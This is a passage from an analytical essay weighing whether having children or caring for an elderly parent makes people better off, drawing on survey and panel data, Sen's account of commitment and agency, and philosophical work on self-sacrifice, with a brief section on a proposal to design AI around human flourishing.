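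The two surveys agree about meaning but differ about life satisfaction. One of several possible reasons is that women's losses and men's gains could cancel out in a combined average. Apostolou and colleagues found no sign that the gap in life satisfaction differed between women and men, which counts against this explanation. But their sample was an eighth the size of the other survey's, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

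They also studied different parents. Apostolou and colleagues counted a 60-year-old with grown-up children as a parent, while Hudde and Jacob included only people under 50 and counted as parents only those with children at home, who are more likely to be short of sleep and money. The choice of countries also matters, since none of the ten countries was Nordic and three were outside Europe. Apostolou and colleagues separated single people who wanted a partner from those who preferred to be single, so they may have removed more of the effect of relationships. Hudde and Jacob's sample is larger and more representative, so their results are the better guide to European parents with children at home, but neither survey followed people from before they had children.

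The gap in meaning seems to last. Rotondi, Allegra and colleagues (2024), in *Enduring maternal brain changes and their role in mediating motherhood's impact*, used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, on people aged 45 to 82. Mothers were about 6 percentage points more likely than childless women to feel that their lives were meaningful, and fathers about 10 points more likely than childless men. Neither mothers nor fathers differed significantly from childless people in happiness. Apostolou and colleagues found a larger gap in meaning for women than for men, so it is unclear which sex gains more.

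### What carers say they gain

There is less evidence on carers. García-Mochón and colleagues asked 610 Spanish carers about meaning and four other rewards. About 88 percent said caring had brought them closer to their relative, 85 percent enjoyed spending time with the relative, and 75 percent thought caring had raised their self-esteem. The most common reward, at 93 percent, was taking pleasure in the relative's pleasant moments.

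Carers who reported more of these rewards tended to report less burden, but the two were far from opposites. Having to change nappies went with a burden score almost 9 points higher, yet it was not among the main predictors of whether carers found caring rewarding. Strong support from friends and family went with a burden score about 11 points lower and greater satisfaction with caring. An adviser who wanted to know how the woman would fare with her father at home could usefully ask which friends and family she could call on for support.

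These answers have the same weakness as parents' statements that children are life's greatest joy. Interviewers visited carers at home and asked whether looking after this person added meaning to their lives, a question that is hard to answer with a no. The study also had no comparison group. A carer may find caring meaningful even if she finds her life as a whole no more meaningful than when she sang in a choir three nights a week. So an adviser can't work out how much meaning the woman would gain from the fact that 80 percent of carers said caring added meaning.

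### How much should meaning count?

Suppose the adviser did know. Taking her father in would lower the woman's life satisfaction by 0.5 points and raise her rating of how worthwhile her activities are by 0.3, both on scales from 0 to 10. To reach a verdict, the adviser combines the two in an index, giving meaning a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and satisfaction the remaining 1 − *w*. The index then changes by:

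−0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.3 × *w* = 0.8*w* − 0.5

This is zero when *w* is 0.625. The adviser recommends the care home if the weight on meaning is lower than that, and the spare room if it is higher. In general, the recommendation changes when the weight equals the loss of satisfaction divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in meaning. If she stood to gain a whole point of meaning, the recommendation would change at a weight of one third.

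If a mother gained meaning from having children and lost no satisfaction, giving meaning any weight above zero would be enough to conclude that parenthood was good for her. Many parents may be in this position. If having children caused the differences in the two surveys, most fathers, better-off mothers and Nordic parents would gain meaning and lose little or no satisfaction. An adviser who gave meaning even a little weight could then easily conclude that parenthood was good for them. The exact weight would matter mostly for people who do lose satisfaction, such as poor or single mothers in countries with less support, and perhaps for carers.

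For those people, the adviser needs a weight for meaning, and one way to get it is to ask. Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026), in *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, asked 2,608 working-age Dutch adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was to them to lead a happy life and a meaningful one. The averages were 8.4 for happy and 7.4 for meaningful. Dividing 7.4 by the sum of the two gives meaning a weight of 0.47, and with that weight the woman's father would go to the care home.

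But these ratings don't show how many points of satisfaction someone would give up for a point of meaning, even if she rates both 10. The average also hides disagreement, since 53 percent rated happiness as more important, 38 percent rated the two equally and 9 percent rated meaning higher. An adviser who applied one weight to everybody would overrule many of them. Using each person's own weight would avoid this, but the adviser would then be relying on that person's values as well as on data about well-being.

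Another option is to infer the weight from what people do. If the woman knows the figures and takes her father in anyway, an economist might conclude that her weight on meaning is at least 0.625. That follows only if nothing matters to her except her own satisfaction and her own sense of meaning, so it doesn't follow if she takes him in because he is frightened of strangers.

Berendsen and colleagues found some reason to doubt that a desire for meaning explains who has children. They asked respondents to rate the lives of fictional people whose circumstances varied at random. On average, respondents thought having children made a life more meaningful but no happier. If a desire for meaning explained who has children, respondents who rated meaning at least as highly as happiness should have been more likely to have them. They were about 4 percentage points less likely, and among people with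 partners there was no difference. This isn't decisive, because having children may itself change what people care about. The ratings are also opinions, and men and women disagreed about fathers. Men thought children raised a man's happiness by 0.27 points, while women thought they lowered it by 0.11.

Even if everyone agreed on a weight, the verdict would still depend on the units, and no survey can show which units are right. Suppose the agreed weight on meaning is 0.6. Measured in points, the index falls by 0.02 if the woman takes her father in. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points and meaning one of 1.5, then measured in standard deviations she loses 0.25 of satisfaction and gains 0.2 of meaning, and the index rises by 0.02. The change of units reverses the advice, although her life and priorities are the same.

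### A proposal to aim AI at flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose building AI systems around a broader goal of this sort, human flourishing, while keeping them safe. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Following earlier research, they take flourishing to include good health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, a virtuous character and close ties to other people. They argue that work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. A system can meet many safety requirements and still flatter its users or waste their time.

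An assistant built this way might ask the woman what sort of daughter she wants to be, as well as how she would cope on five hours' sleep. But an index with five components needs four weights, rather than the one needed for two components, and each weight raises the same difficulties.

Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as "a single objective to maximize", and they do not propose such an index. They worry that a system meant to promote flourishing could become paternalistic if it nudged people towards hidden assumptions about the good life and presented this as kindness. They argue that users and communities should choose the goals. For example, a user might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, or one that holds her to her long-term aims. They call this "consented guidance" and distinguish it from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets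 the aims.

This is a good answer for people who already know what they want. The woman is asking for advice partly because she hasn't decided how much her evenings matter compared with her father's company. If the assistant asks her to rank her priorities before it helps, the wording and order of its questions may influence her ranking, as the question about dates influenced students' reports of their happiness. Many other users will never state their priorities, so the assistant will have to rely on defaults its developer chose. The proposal therefore avoids paternalism only to the extent that people choose their priorities themselves.

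### Whether a wider measure is wide enough

Suppose a hospice near the woman's home needs volunteers, and helping there on Saturdays would give her as much sense of meaning as living with her father, without making her less satisfied. An index of her satisfaction and meaning then ranks putting him in a care home and volunteering above having him live in her spare room, as long as it gives satisfaction any weight. She might well find this advice beside the point, because she wanted her father to have breakfast with somebody who knows him, and volunteering at the hospice wouldn't achieve that.

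Defenders can reply that the example is unrealistic because she would feel guilty about the care home, and her guilt would affect her scores. More generally, people find meaning in doing things for others, so a measure of meaning already reflects that concern. When Berendsen and colleagues asked what matters for a meaningful life, the most common answer was helping others, given by 53 percent.

The reply is right that the index would pick up some of this concern, but it would measure how she feels about helping, which can differ from how much she helps. Suppose her father would be calmer in the care home, where staff are awake all night, but she would feel more useful with him in the spare room. The index could then rate the spare room higher. If she cares about him, she would want to know that he would be better off in the care home, even though moving him there would make her own life feel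 emptier.

The Spanish carers' answers fit this. The reward they mentioned most often was pleasure in their relative's pleasant moments. People feel that pleasure because they already want the relative to be happy, so it would be strange to treat the relative's happiness as just a means to the carer's pleasure.

Adding character or close relationships to the index doesn't solve the problem, because those are also features of the woman's own life. An adviser could add her father's well-being, but the total would no longer measure how well her life goes. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from the other things that person has reason to pursue. If he is right, the woman could reasonably take her father in even if she expected to score lower on every measure of her own life.

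## The view that people may choose against their own well-being

Sen, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1998, has defended this view since the 1970s. He began by criticizing how economists explain people's choices.

### Sympathy and commitment

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) begins with the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, whose first principle of economics was that people act only from self-interest. Edgeworth did not believe this of the people around him, but he thought it accurate enough for war and trade. He defended it by attacking one alternative, the idea that people aim at everybody's happiness. Sen objects that this ignores the motives in between, such as concern for family, friends or neighbours. A woman who would give up her job for her father but not for a stranger fits neither description.

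Economists can still make her look selfish by a trick that Sen calls "definitional egoism". If she picks the spare room over the care home, they say she prefers it, and they define her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. By this definition, as long as her choices are consistent, she always maximizes her own utility, however much she gives away. This is harmless if "utility" only labels what she picks, but it misleads anyone who thinks higher utility means she is better off.

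Sen thinks the approach presumes too little, because economists can learn about people's welfare without watching their choices, for instance by asking them. He thinks it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. The approach cannot accommodate evidence such as a survey in which a carer's life satisfaction falls after a decision she would make again.

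Sen then distinguishes two ways in which people care about others. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, their introduction to a set of papers on his essay, that people act from sympathy when their own welfare depends on how others are doing, as when helping makes them feel better. In Sen's example, if the thought of other people being tortured makes you ill, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and will do something to stop it, you have what he calls a commitment.

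Sen considers acting from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because you ease your own pain by easing somebody else's. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, adds that Sen's essay contains two kinds of sympathy, one that is only a feeling and one that leads to action. Sen's charge of egoism applies to the action, not to merely being upset.

Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen argues that the first boy would have lost nothing if sympathy had made him want the small apple, because he would have enjoyed his friend's pleasure. His anger suggests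 that he would have taken it out of good manners, even though it would have left him worse off. Peacock, in the *Introduction* to a book about Sen's essay, thinks the example leaves much unclear, partly because the boy might be angry about his friend's rudeness rather than the apple.

A clearer test would be to offer the woman with the spare room a pill that permanently stopped her worrying about her father. If she were taking him in only to end her distress, she could take the pill, choose the cheapest care home and keep her evenings free. If she would still take him in, she is also acting from commitment. Most carers probably act from both motives, and few could say how much each contributes.

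Sen first defines commitment as choosing something you believe will be worse for you than another available option. He then widens the definition to include choices that happen to be best for you, provided you would have made them even if they were not. Peacock therefore concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in the welfare she expects. This means a carer can be both committed and happy. A fall in her life satisfaction also would not prove that she acted from commitment, because she might have expected to enjoy caring more than she did.

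### Well-being and agency

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen (1985) turned from motives to ways of judging how a person is doing. He distinguishes a person's well-being, or how well her own life goes, from her agency, which concerns everything she has reason to pursue. Sen insists that neither can be reduced to the other. His idea of well-being is broader than subjective well-being because it includes health and the ability to take part in social life, whether or not they make her feel better.

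He combines this with a distinction between what people achieve and what they are free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the resulting four-cell grid, which might look like this for a daughter who gives up her job to care for her father.

| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How her own life goes after she resigns. She sleeps badly, has less money and misses her colleagues, but enjoys some of her father's company. | The lives she could have for herself, including one in which she keeps her job and her evenings while he lives in a care home. |
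| Agency | How far her aims come about, including those for other people. Her father is calm and has breakfast with someone who knows him. | Her power to bring those aims about. It depends on whether she can afford to resign and whether his doctors think he can live safely at her house. |

More agency freedom can lower her well-being. Suppose she cannot afford to resign, so her father goes into a care home and she rates her life a 7. A year later, an aunt leaves her enough money to live on for five years. She could spend it on holidays, but she resigns and brings her father home, and her rating falls to 6.5. The inheritance increased both of her freedoms, but her well-being fell because she used the money for his sake.

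In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen illustrates this with a doctor who wants to work in a very poor country but cannot afford to go. When her income rises, she goes, though she could have used the money to live more comfortably at home. Her own well-being falls as she achieves more of what she cares about.

Someone who cared only about her own well-being and judged her options correctly would turn down any new option that was worse for her, so she would normally never lose in this way. The one exception is an option that hurts her even if she declines it. Before the inheritance, the daughter could not afford to resign, so nobody could blame her for the care home. Afterwards, she might feel guilty every time she drove away from it.

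In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) questions how economists value options. They call the combinations of goods that a shopper can afford her budget set, and they usually value it only by what she picks, so they would call her just as well off if everything else in it vanished. Suppose the only care home in a district closes, but a daughter was going to take her father in anyway. On the usual view, she has lost nothing. Sen replies that she may have lost something that matters in itself, because she can no longer refuse. Whether she is less free is a separate question from whether the loss of freedom is bad for her, and Sen thinks economists often confuse the two.

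### Why parents would refuse a happier life without their child

Suppose two parents could give their two-year-old daughter to another family, who would love her just as much. A drug would make her and her parents forget each other, and from then on the parents would rate their lives 8 instead of 7. Most parents would presumably be horrified. They would not be refusing for her sake, since she would do equally well in either family. Sen's distinction allows for such a refusal but does not explain it.

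People may choose against their own well-being partly because they want more than experiences. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know you are in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so you need not stay out to look after them. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and he suggested that they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. The machine could give parents the experience of bedtime stories and first steps without the tantrums, but no real child would be listening to the stories. Parents who want to raise their daughter, and not just to feel content, have the same reason to reject the drug.

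People may also refuse the machine because they dislike change. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their life outside, about half preferred to stay. This weakens the claim that people value reality above everything else. It does less to weaken the claim that people refuse because they are attached to others, since the students who chose to stay may have been thinking of the friends and family they would leave behind.

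Nozick's example also doesn't settle which side of Sen's distinction the refusal falls on, because parents could refuse for either of two reasons. Perhaps raising a real child makes their own lives go better, even if it feels no better. In that case hedonism is wrong about well-being, but the parents are still pursuing their own well-being. Or perhaps they care about something besides how their own lives go.

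Bernard Williams, in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), offers a different explanation based on "ground projects", which give people's lives much of their meaning and a reason to go on living. Such a project need not be selfish, and someone might even die for it. Williams was arguing against moral theories under which people must drop their projects whenever the general good requires it. He thought it unreasonable to ask people to give up what makes them want to live at all, even for the good of the world.

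Williams's argument extends naturally to happiness, although this was not his target. The parents have to judge the offer as the people they are now, and much of what they do, including going to work, is for their daughter. The extra point of satisfaction would go to two people who cared nothing about her. The parents have little reason to want to become those people, however cheerful they would be. Williams also discusses a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such cases, Williams thinks he has had "one thought too many". The same may be true of parents who check the happiness figures before refusing to give up their daughter.

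Williams's account explains why the parents would find the offer absurd, but it does not show that everyone with a ground project is right to keep it, since gamblers and fanatics can have ground projects too.

Harry Frankfurt's account centres on love. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he describes it as a concern for somebody's good for that person's own sake, and he treats parents' love for young children as an especially pure case. Such love allows no substitutes, so parents would not exchange their child for an equally charming two-year-old, let alone for a higher happiness score. Frankfurt also thinks that children are so valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love is not a response to value the parents have noticed.

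Love can also limit what people are able to choose. In *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt imagines a mother who concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give her child up for adoption. When the time comes, she finds she cannot do it because she cares so much, even though she has found no flaw in her reasoning. Frankfurt does not regard this as mere weakness of will.

Frankfurt only partly agrees with Sen. He argues that people need something to love, and that people who love someone make that person's interests their own. He concludes that a lover's selflessness serves her self-interest, so the apparent conflict between the two largely disappears. On this account, the woman with the spare room loses less than one would infer from her satisfaction score, although she gets the benefits of loving her father only if she cares about him for his own sake.

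Love for a particular person explains why parents stand by their children better than it explains why people have children. The woman has known her father for 41 years, but a couple deciding whether to have a first child have no child to love yet, and may not be able to imagine loving one. They can still have a goal of the kind Sen describes, such as bringing up a child well. But that goal may be much weaker than the love that would later make the trade unthinkable, so the parents' refusal is weak evidence about whether a childless couple should start a family.

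### Whether the sacrifice is good for her after all

Many philosophers would reject Sen's separation of agency from well-being. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, sets out the view that what is good for people is getting what they want. Most people who hold this view agree that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good. Some versions count only desires that people would keep if they knew all the facts. If the woman knows how hard life with her father will be and still wants it more than anything else, having him there seems to be best for her on this view, even if her sleep and life satisfaction suffer.

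Overvold, in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* (1980), argued that this cannot be right, because it would make self-sacrifice impossible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a person's self-interest is whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, when she knows the facts.
2. Anyone who acts voluntarily and knows the facts does what she most wants to do.
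3. So every voluntary and informed act is in the person's own interest.
4. But self-sacrifice is a voluntary and informed act that goes against the person's own interest.
5. So nobody can ever sacrifice herself.

A soldier who knowingly throws himself on a grenade to save his friends would then be acting in his own interest. Overvold thought people clearly can make sacrifices, so he rejected the assumption in the first step. Sen found a similar fault in definitional egoism, which also rules out by definition something people appear to do.

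The obvious fix is to exclude some desires, and Overvold proposed counting only those that a person has to be alive to satisfy. The woman's wish to look after her father herself would count, but her wish that he be comfortable next year would not, because he could be comfortable even if she were dead. The soldier's act would again qualify as a sacrifice, because his friends can survive without him and so his wish that they survive would not count.

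Overvold's proposal gives odd results for carers, though. Two sisters might share the work equally and lose the same amount of sleep, but one wants their father to have good care and the other wants to be the one who gives it. On this proposal, only the second sister benefits from getting what she wants. Many carers want both things and have never separated them. The proposal also counts a daughter's wish to give her father a kidney, because she has to be alive to do it, yet giving up a kidney looks like a sacrifice. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, found the restriction counterintuitive and rejected desire theories of well-being altogether.

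Derek Parfit discussed a different restriction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), counting only desires about one's own life. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and wanting her to recover. If she recovers but he never hears of it, her recovery does not seem to make his life go better. Parfit contrasts this with an exiled parent who never learns what became of his children. One is unemployable because of the education he gave her, and another has become a petty thief. If his mistakes are partly to blame, his life has gone worse, even though he does not know it, because he badly wanted to be a successful parent.

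Parfit's restriction fits parents and carers better than Overvold's, but the boundary it draws is blurred. If the exile's children failed through bad luck alone, he could say he had still been a good parent, but few parents would find much comfort in that. What parents want for themselves overlaps too much with what they want for their children to separate the two neatly.

A desire theorist can also explain self-sacrifice without excluding any desires, by adding up how well they are satisfied over a whole lifetime. The choice that satisfies the woman's strongest desire on the day she decides may satisfy her desires less over her lifetime. Suppose that on that day her wish to have her father at home has a strength of 9 and her wish to keep her present life has a strength of 6, so she takes him in. Over the following years she also wants sleep, privacy and interesting work. If the strengths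 of all the desires she satisfies add up to 40 with her father at home, but would have added up to 55 with him in a care home, she has ended up with less of what she wanted. She can know this in advance and still choose to take him in, because her future wish for sleep matters less to her now than her father does, so her sacrifice can be both voluntary and fully informed.

This is probably the best reply to Overvold, but the result depends on how the theorist calculates the total. If the woman's wish to have her father near stays strong for years and is counted again each day, the total could favour the spare room. Heathwood notes that desire theorists disagree about whether it matters how long a person holds a desire. If the total did favour the spare room, the theorist would have to say that an exhausted and miserable carer had made no sacrifice.

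One could instead deny that a sacrifice has to leave a person worse off overall. People say that a mother sacrificed her career for her children even when they think she gained on balance, because she gave up something important for somebody else. This definition removes Overvold's contradiction, but it does not settle whether the woman with the spare room would be better or worse off, which is what she would want to know if she asked for advice.

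Both sides of this dispute agree that the happiness data would not show that she chose badly, even if her life satisfaction and her sense of meaning both fell. An unrestricted desire theorist can say that taking her father in is still good for her, because she gets what she most wants. Sen can say that it is bad for her but that she has good reason to do it.

### Whether commitment makes sense

Sen also makes the more radical claim, which has drawn more criticism, that people do not always act in pursuit of their own goals. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality* describes how he separates three assumptions about the self. The first and narrowest is that a person's welfare depends only on what she herself gets, which is false if she sympathizes with others. The second is that her only goal is her own welfare, which is false of a woman who puts her father's comfort before her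 own. The third, which Sen's more radical claim rejects, is that she always acts in pursuit of her own goals, whatever they are.

Philip Pettit, in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), accepts that people can have unselfish goals but cannot see how anyone could intentionally act on a goal that was not their own. On this view, if a woman cancels a holiday because her father wants company, keeping him company has become her goal. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If something outside the woman moves her, the action does not express her agency, but if something inside her does, the commitment has not displaced her goals. Cudd thinks a broader theory of agency can avoid the dilemma, but it remains on the standard theory.

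Sen answers with an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You have a window seat on a plane, and your neighbour asks you to pull down the shade so he can see his computer game better. You think the game is silly and would like to enjoy the sun, but you pull the shade down. Sen says that you are letting your neighbour pursue his goal, without adopting it as your own, because you do not think your own goals should always come first. He argues more generally in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include other people's welfare.

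The same thing happens in families. Suppose the woman's father likes to bet on horses, and she drives him to the betting shop on Saturdays. She does not want him to bet and would be pleased if the shop closed. But she thinks he should be able to spend his own money as he likes.

Pettit can reply that she does have a goal, to respect her father's wishes. That is true if a goal is whatever explains an intentional action, but then the claim that people always pursue their own goals is as empty as the claim that they always maximize their own utility. If a goal is an outcome that a person wants to bring about, Sen's claim is much more plausible, since respect for her father limits how she pursues the outcomes she wants. Much of the disagreement comes from these two uses of "goal".

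Another defence of Sen relies on shared goals. In Peter and Schmid's symposium, Schmid argues that members of a group can together pursue an aim that none of them has individually. Three siblings who take turns caring for their father might each say "we are looking after Dad", and each might do her share because it is her turn, not because she has worked out that it serves a goal of her own. This seems true to how many families talk, although a critic could ask why each sibling does not just have the goal of doing her part.

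In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), Daniel Hausman objects to a different part of Sen's account, the suggestion that committed people choose against their preferences. He thinks economists should use "preference" for a person's ranking of her options after she has considered everything that matters to her, including her duties. In that sense the woman prefers to take her father in, partly because of her commitment. Hausman agrees with Sen that such a preference does not show what is good for her.

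Hausman's usage is clear and avoids the paradox of choosing what one does not prefer. Sen worries that economists will forget the definition and treat the woman's choice as evidence that she is better off. In *Rational Fools* he proposed using several rankings for one person. If the woman considered only her own comfort, she would put the care home first. If she also considered how much she would worry about her father, she might rank the two options equally. The ranking that matches her actual choice puts the spare room first. The "rational fool" of Sen's title has a single ranking for all these purposes and cannot tell them apart. Thirteen philosophers and economists continued the argument in *Rationality and commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2007), which ends with another reply by Sen.

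The woman doesn't need Sen's radical claim, because her father's comfort can be her own goal. She needs only the claim that people can have goals besides their own welfare, which neither Pettit nor Hausman denies. It is harder to tell whether she has good reason for this goal. Another daughter might have brothers who assumed from the start that she would do the caring, and might never have thought of refusing. She might resign from the same kind of job, lose the same half point of life satisfaction and give the same explanation, that he is her father. Sen's agency goals are ones that a person has reason to pursue, but this second daughter may only have learned to want what her family expected of her.

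## Whether having children lowers life satisfaction

If having a child did not lower life satisfaction, the three views would often give a couple the same advice. Many surveys suggest that it does, though only slightly. Studies that better separate the effect of having a child from other differences between parents and non-parents generally find less evidence of a lasting loss.

### Comparing parents with other people

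*Children, unhappiness and family finances* (Blanchflower and Clark, 2020) made one of the largest comparisons of people with and without children at home. It pooled 42 of the Europe-wide Eurobarometer surveys from 2009 to 2019, in which more than 1.2 million people in 35 countries rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 4. Those with children at home scored 0.017 points lower, or about 0.02 standard deviations, after adjustment for age, sex, education, employment, marital status and country. With so many respondents, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a couple deciding whether to have a child could safely ignore it.

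The gap also varies by country. People with children were less satisfied in 14 of the 35 countries, including France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and more satisfied in 10, including Germany, Italy and Finland. There was no clear difference in the other 11.

Such a comparison could be biased in either direction. Happier couples are more likely to have children, which makes parenthood look better than it is. But like Hudde and Jacob's, the survey counts only children living at home, so contented parents of grown-up children can count as childless. It also includes stepchildren. Married people who lived only with children from a previous marriage scored 0.08 points below married people with no children at home, while those living with children of their current marriage scored only 0.009 below. Some of the average gap may therefore come from earlier break-ups and complicated households.

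Controlling for other variables can also bias these comparisons. Priebe (2020), in *Quasi-experimental evidence for the causal link between fertility and subjective well-being*, points out that several of the usual controls both influence whether people have children and change when they do. Adjusting for employment, for example, can hide the effect of giving up work on a mother's satisfaction. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out, so such comparisons can't establish even whether having a child raises or lowers life satisfaction.

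### Following the same people through a birth

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) uses twenty years of data from a German survey to compare the life satisfaction that 1,497 men and 1,592 women reported before and after a birth. It estimates a separate effect for each of the four years before the birth and for each year after it, with a final category for five years or more. The later estimates would stay as high as the first if a child raised satisfaction permanently, and would be zero if parents adapted completely.

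The results were consistent with life satisfaction returning fully to its earlier level after a birth, though the study could have missed a small long-run effect. By contrast, men who became unemployed showed little sign of getting used to it.

In *Happiness*, Myrskylä and Margolis (2012) followed 4,513 people in Germany for an average of 12 years and 2,689 in Britain for an average of 10. All of them had no children when they joined the surveys and later had a first child. Their happiness rose in the years around the first birth, then fell back to about where it had been.

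The British measure of happiness could miss a lasting change. Interviewers asked whether people had recently been feeling reasonably happy, with answers ranging from "much less happy than usual" to "more happy than usual". A father who had been happier for five years might by then think of that as usual. But Myrskylä and Margolis got very similar results from a British question about life satisfaction, which interviewers asked less regularly, and the Germans rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year.

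According to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, another study by the same two researchers found that life satisfaction in Germany fell more in the year after a first birth than it does after unemployment, divorce or the death of a partner. The two findings may be compatible. If the fall starts from the high point around the birth, parents' satisfaction can drop a long way and still end up no lower than where it began.

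In these studies, the measured change in life satisfaction depends heavily on the starting point. Myrskylä and Margolis (2014) note that happiness rises before the birth, so the child may not be the only cause of the changes over time. Suppose a woman rates her life 7.0 while she is single, 7.4 once she has settled down with a partner, 7.7 in her baby's first year and 7.2 when the child is three. Her final rating is 0.2 points higher than when she was single, 0.2 lower than when she settled down and 0.5 lower than at its peak. None of these figures measures the effect of the child, which depends on how she would have rated her life by then without a child.

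Some researchers try to estimate the effect of having children on life satisfaction by matching parents with childless people who had similar backgrounds and attitudes to family life before the parents had children. *The Wished-For Children* (Huebener and Odermatt, 2025) cites one such study that found lasting gains for German mothers and another that found gains in Britain, especially for men. *Parenthood and Well-Being* (Roeters, Mandemakers and Voorpostel, 2016) followed 2,604 people in Switzerland and found that parenthood increased well-being for women but not for men. However, *The Wished-For Children* also cites recent evidence, including a study of Austria and Denmark, that parenthood harms mental health, particularly that of mothers.

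Overall, the panel studies suggest that a large, lasting fall in life satisfaction is unlikely, but their results differ on whether there is a lasting gain and who gets it. They also mostly cover parents of young children. A useful survey must include parents from before the birth, and Blanchflower and Clark note that few surveys have run long enough to show much about the parents of teenagers.

An average effect near zero could mean that children hardly affect life satisfaction, or that they have large positive and negative effects that cancel out. Pollmann-Schult (2014), in *Parenthood and Life Satisfaction*, argues for the second explanation. In German data on 16,021 people, parenthood by itself had a substantial and lasting positive effect, but the money and time spent on children offset it. Every child takes some money and time, so couples can't expect the positive effect alone. But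 if this account is right, changes in how much money and time children take could make the overall effect positive for some parents and negative for others.

### When chance decides who has a child

Fertility treatment comes fairly close to assigning births at random. During in-vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Whether a birth follows depends partly on age and health and partly on luck. In Germany, about 32 percent of transfers lead to a birth among women aged 30 to 34, and 8 percent among women aged 41 to 44.

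Huebener and Odermatt studied people who had tried IVF, comparing those who had a biological child with those who did not. Their data came from a German survey from 2021 and 2022 and included 1,174 observations from 722 people. About 34 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men had no biological child. The researchers adjusted for age, education, religion and other background characteristics, but not for work or income, which having a child can change.

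The table shows their estimates of the effect of having a child. The standard errors in brackets measure how uncertain each estimate is. If the method is sound, the true effect will usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Effect of having a child on | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | +0.135 (0.161) | +0.561 (0.182) |
| Being in paid work (percentage points) | −10.8 (3.3) | −1.5 (1.8) |
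| Working hours per week | −12.3 (1.4) | −0.6 (1.2) |
| Share of household tasks done mainly by the respondent (percentage points) | +8.9 (2.0) | +0.4 (2.3) |
| Feeling that one does much more than one's fair share (percentage points) | +8.1 (3.7) | +0.9 (2.3) |
| Satisfaction with the relationship (0–10) | −0.61 (0.15) | −0.24 (0.18) |

Fathers gained about a third of a standard deviation in life satisfaction. The best estimate for mothers is a small gain, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.45. The difference between mothers and fathers, about 0.4 points, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.2.

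Huebener and Odermatt then divided the parents by the age of their oldest child. Mothers were clearly more satisfied than childless women only in the child's first year, when mothers are typically on paid leave. After that the difference was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out a loss of more than 0.28 points or a gain of more than 0.35. Fathers' gains averaged 0.58 points and lasted until the child was nine. These figures compare different families with children of different ages, rather than following the same families over time.

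Having children reduced mothers' working hours much more than fathers'. Childless women in the study worked 33.8 hours a week on average, and mothers worked about 12 hours less. The difference was still nearly 11 hours when the oldest child was between 6 and 11. Fathers worked about 3 hours less in the first five years, after which the difference disappeared.

Huebener and Odermatt suggest that this division of work is one reason mothers' gains don't last. Mothers did more of the housework and argued about it more, and more of them thought the arrangement unfair. Fathers did not report doing less than their fair share. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Mothers' life satisfaction also held up even though they were much less satisfied with their relationships. Presumably something else about having a child made up for this, as Pollmann-Schult's account would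 predict.

The study only approximates a lottery, because the survey did not record how many times people tried IVF or whether their child came from the treatment. Some couples say they stop treatment because of stress and arguments. The childless group may therefore have had worse relationships from the start, which would make children look better for life satisfaction than they are. But people with and without children had similar backgrounds, and adding or removing control variables barely changed the results.

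Everyone in the study had also wanted a child enough to go through expensive and stressful treatment. That removes one problem with ordinary surveys, which mix people who wanted children with people who didn't, but the results may not apply to unplanned pregnancies or to couples who are unsure. Huebener and Odermatt think people who want a child this much may gain more from having one than most parents do, so they find it more surprising that mothers had no lasting gain.

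### What disappointment does to the comparison

The childless people in the German study had wanted a child and failed to have one, and some may still have been unhappy about it. Suppose couples rate their lives 7.4 before treatment, and afterward those who succeed rate them 7.5 and those who fail rate them 7.0. Comparing the two groups, a child appears to add half a point, although the parents are only 0.1 points more satisfied than they were before. Huebener and Odermatt acknowledge that they can't separate out this disappointment, and they consider it debatable whether it biases the result or is part of the effect.

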